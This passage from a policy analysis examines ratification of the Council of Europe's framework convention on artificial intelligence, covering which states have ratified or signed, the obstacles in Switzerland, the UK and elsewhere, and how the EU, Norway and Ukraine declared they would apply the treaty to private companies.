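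CDNET's mandate may run out before the Conference exists. The treaty can take effect by the end of 2027 only if the missing ratifications arrive by 31 August of that year. If they come later, the Committee of Ministers will have to extend the mandate or find another custodian.

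## Who has ratified since 2024 and where the missing ratifications could come from

The convention has two of the five ratifications it needs. The EU ratified in May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly record kept by its Treaty Office. The November record, as of the 27th, has no entry for the AI treaty. The Treaty Office's front page, which carries only a few recent items, had no entry for it on 2 December either.

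Bosnia and Herzegovina belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, so its ratification counts towards both the five ratifications required and the three of those that must come from Council of Europe member states. The treaty now needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If all three arrived before the end of December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

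Signatures have come faster than ratifications. The convention had ten signatories on the first day, eleven by the end of 2024 and eighteen by the end of 2025. Armenia signed in January 2026, North Macedonia in May and Albania on 15 June, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 on 23 October. The table combines the database's list of signatories with the two ratifications.

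| Who may sign | Number | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | The five |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 1 | The five and the three |
| Non-members that joined the negotiations | 11 | 5 | 0 | The five |
| EU member states | 27 | 0 | 0 | Neither, while the EU joins alone |

As the last row shows, most of the Council of Europe's members will not add to the count. Jasper Finke, the German negotiator, said in a May 2025 session transcribed by Digital Watch that EU member states would not sign or ratify, and that "it will just be the EU". He was speaking personally, but the EU's decision of April 2026 confirms what he said.

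That leaves 18 member states that could still provide the two missing ratifications. Fourteen of them have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed and would have to do so before ratifying.

### How the first two ratified

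The EU signed the convention in 2024 and ratified it 20 months later. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (Despite that headline, the vote cleared the way for ratification, not signature.) EU governments approved the treaty in April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

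The EU spent most of that time on procedure, because it already had the AI Act. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew during the negotiations that complying with the Act would satisfy the EU's obligations under the convention. Most other signatories have no comparable law, so they must either write one or decide that their existing rules are enough.

Bosnia and Herzegovina took less than eleven months to ratify the treaty. Its government endorsed joining in 2025 and told the Ministry for Human Rights and Refugees to sign, according to *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025). The ministry was then to send the papers to the Foreign Ministry, which would start the ratification procedure. The country signed on 9 December 2025. It ratified the treaty on the same day as Council of Europe treaties on trafficking in human organs and on the protection of lawyers.

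Ratifying three unrelated treaties together looks routine and gives little reason to think that AI was a special priority. It shows that a state with a small administration can ratify quickly, but not that the state is ready to carry out the AI convention's duties, such as giving an independent oversight body enough expertise and money.

If the three newest signatories took as long to ratify as Bosnia and Herzegovina did, Armenia would ratify in mid-December 2026, North Macedonia in late March 2027 and Albania in early May, and the treaty would take effect on 1 September 2027. This schedule is optimistic, because the other eleven member states on the list have all had longer than that and none has ratified.

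### Switzerland

Switzerland, Schneider's own country, is unlikely to be among the first five to ratify. Its government, the Federal Council, settled its approach to AI in February 2025 and signed the convention on that basis on 27 March, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a newsletter from the law firm Kellerhals Carrard. The government decided against a law for all sectors modelled on the AI Act. *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, a briefing from the law firm Wenger Vieli, describes the Swiss approach as lean, with targeted rules, and centred on implementing the convention.

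The treaty therefore matters more to Swiss law than to EU law, because the EU regulation that arrived alongside it already covered most of the same subjects. The treaty is a main reason for Switzerland to write new rules, which makes ratification there slower.

The Federal Office of Justice held a working day on implementing the convention on 27 October 2025, with discussion groups on separate themes, and sent participants 39 pages of preparatory material (Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025)). On 28 October 2026, the Federal Council took note of the progress and of first results from OFCOM, the office where Schneider works. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that the federal government is preparing binding measures and that guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement them. A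 stocktaking exercise is meant to establish where public authorities use AI and where the risks lie.

The binding part of Switzerland's AI regulation should go out for consultation in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). Cantons, political parties and interest groups will then comment on a draft, normally for at least three months. The government then revises the draft and sends a bill to Parliament. If Parliament passes it, opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Even without a referendum, Switzerland probably won't ratify before 2028.

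On this timetable, Schneider's hope that the treaty will enter into force "very soon" depends on other governments ratifying it. His own government is also cautious about international rules. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department includes OFCOM, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI is positive if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). The convention may well be minimal enough for Rösti, since it leaves governments so much choice, but his remark suggests that Switzerland will be slow to back the "many more" binding norms that Schneider expects to follow.

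### Norway and its neighbours in the EU market

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein could bring the treaty into force by themselves, since three ratifications are missing and all three countries are Council of Europe members that have signed. They also have a legal advantage over Switzerland because they belong to the European Economic Area, which extends most EU single-market law to them. The AI Act is the kind of law the EEA covers. Once the Act applies there, they can meet much of the convention in the same way as the EU.

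Norway has already promised to apply the full rules to private companies, so it has one fewer political choice to make. Even so, Norway and Iceland both signed on the first day, and more than two years later neither has ratified. They may prefer to put the AI Act into national law first, in which case their ratifications could come close together.

Similar reasoning applies to the signatories that are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Candidates have to bring their laws into line with the EU's, so a government serious about joining will need rules like the AI Act anyway. But a candidate that entered the EU before ratifying the convention would presumably fall under the rule that only the Union joins, and could no longer count towards the three.

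Moldova and Ukraine have both ratified other Council of Europe treaties but not the AI convention. On 15 May 2026, the day the EU ratified the AI convention in Moldova's capital, Moldova ratified an update to the organisation's data protection treaty, and Ukraine ratified the convention that sets up an international claims commission for war damage, according to the Council of Europe's record for that month. Moldova also ratified the claims convention in October. Both governments can evidently get treaties ratified, and for Ukraine a claims commission is understandably more urgent than AI.

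### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom also signed on the first day, and its ratification procedure is fairly short. The government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and can ratify if neither House objects. New legislation is needed only if existing law doesn't meet the treaty's requirements.

The reasons for delay are therefore more likely to be political. Hoxtell groups Britain with the United States as a supporter of "light" regulation that puts economic growth and national security first. But Britain got the flexibility over private companies it sought in the negotiations, so the final text should not be hard for it to accept. Britain's ratification would be the most useful of those still missing from member states, because few of the others have an AI industry whose conduct matters much abroad.

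### What three declarations reveal about implementation

Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had filed a private-sector declaration by 23 October 2026. Norway and Ukraine filed theirs when they signed and are not yet bound by the treaty. The three declarations already differ enough to affect how the treaty would work for a company.

Norway's declaration commits it, in a single sentence, to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without naming a law or limiting the commitment to certain systems. A rejected job applicant in Norway could therefore expect the treaty's rules on information and complaints to apply to a firm that sells software for ranking applicants, once Norway had ratified the treaty and put those rules into national law.

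The EU makes the same commitment but says how it will carry it out. Its declaration covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and relies mainly on the AI Act, supplemented by other EU laws. The job-ranking software would face strict rules because the Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Many other systems face few or no duties under the Act, so people affected by them would depend on data protection and other laws to provide what the convention requires. If the EU weakened the AI Act, it would still have the same duties under the convention but a weaker means of meeting them.

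Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. It could regulate the job-ranking firm, encourage a code of conduct or do something in between, and applicants can't tell from its declaration which it will choose. If Ukraine later adopts rules like the AI Act as it works toward joining the EU, it could amend the declaration and move to the first option. A second Ukrainian declaration excludes territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains full control of its borders, so it would not be responsible for AI systems it cannot regulate.

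Bosnia and Herzegovina had to make its declaration when it ratified on 28 October. The other signatories do not have to choose yet, and the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have not committed to a choice.

### Ratification beyond Europe

Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, five other EU states and the European Commission among those that put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. They gave up little by accepting a looser text, since the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the convention required.

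So far the concession has brought signatures from outside Europe but no ratifications. Five of the eleven non-members that took part in the negotiations have signed: the United States, Israel, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. In May 2025 Finke hoped for signatures from Latin America, and Uruguay signed that September. Every signatory since then has been a Council of Europe member.

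The United States was the most important potential ratification. Hoxtell reports that the Biden administration wanted a treaty that would build agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI, partly as a tool in their rivalry with China. American negotiators also did not want to get ahead of Congress, which was still debating its own approach, so they favoured high-level principles and a treaty limited to the public sector. They had little domestic law to build on beyond executive orders.

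President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Ratifying the convention as a formal treaty would also require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American ratification under Trump is therefore unlikely, even though the signature still stands. The convention can enter into force without the United States, but the country with the most influential AI companies would then have no duties under it. China, which took no part in the negotiations, would have none either.

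Two years is too short a time to conclude that the convention won't attract a wide membership. Most of the Budapest Convention's Parties from outside the Council of Europe also joined late. But the one that joined early was the United States, which is a less likely prospect for the AI convention than Canada or Japan. Canada and Japan helped secure the flexible text and could ratify without applying its full rules to private companies, so the wording on companies probably isn't what is delaying them. Either could still be a founding Party, since only two of the three missing ratifications have to come from Council of Europe members.
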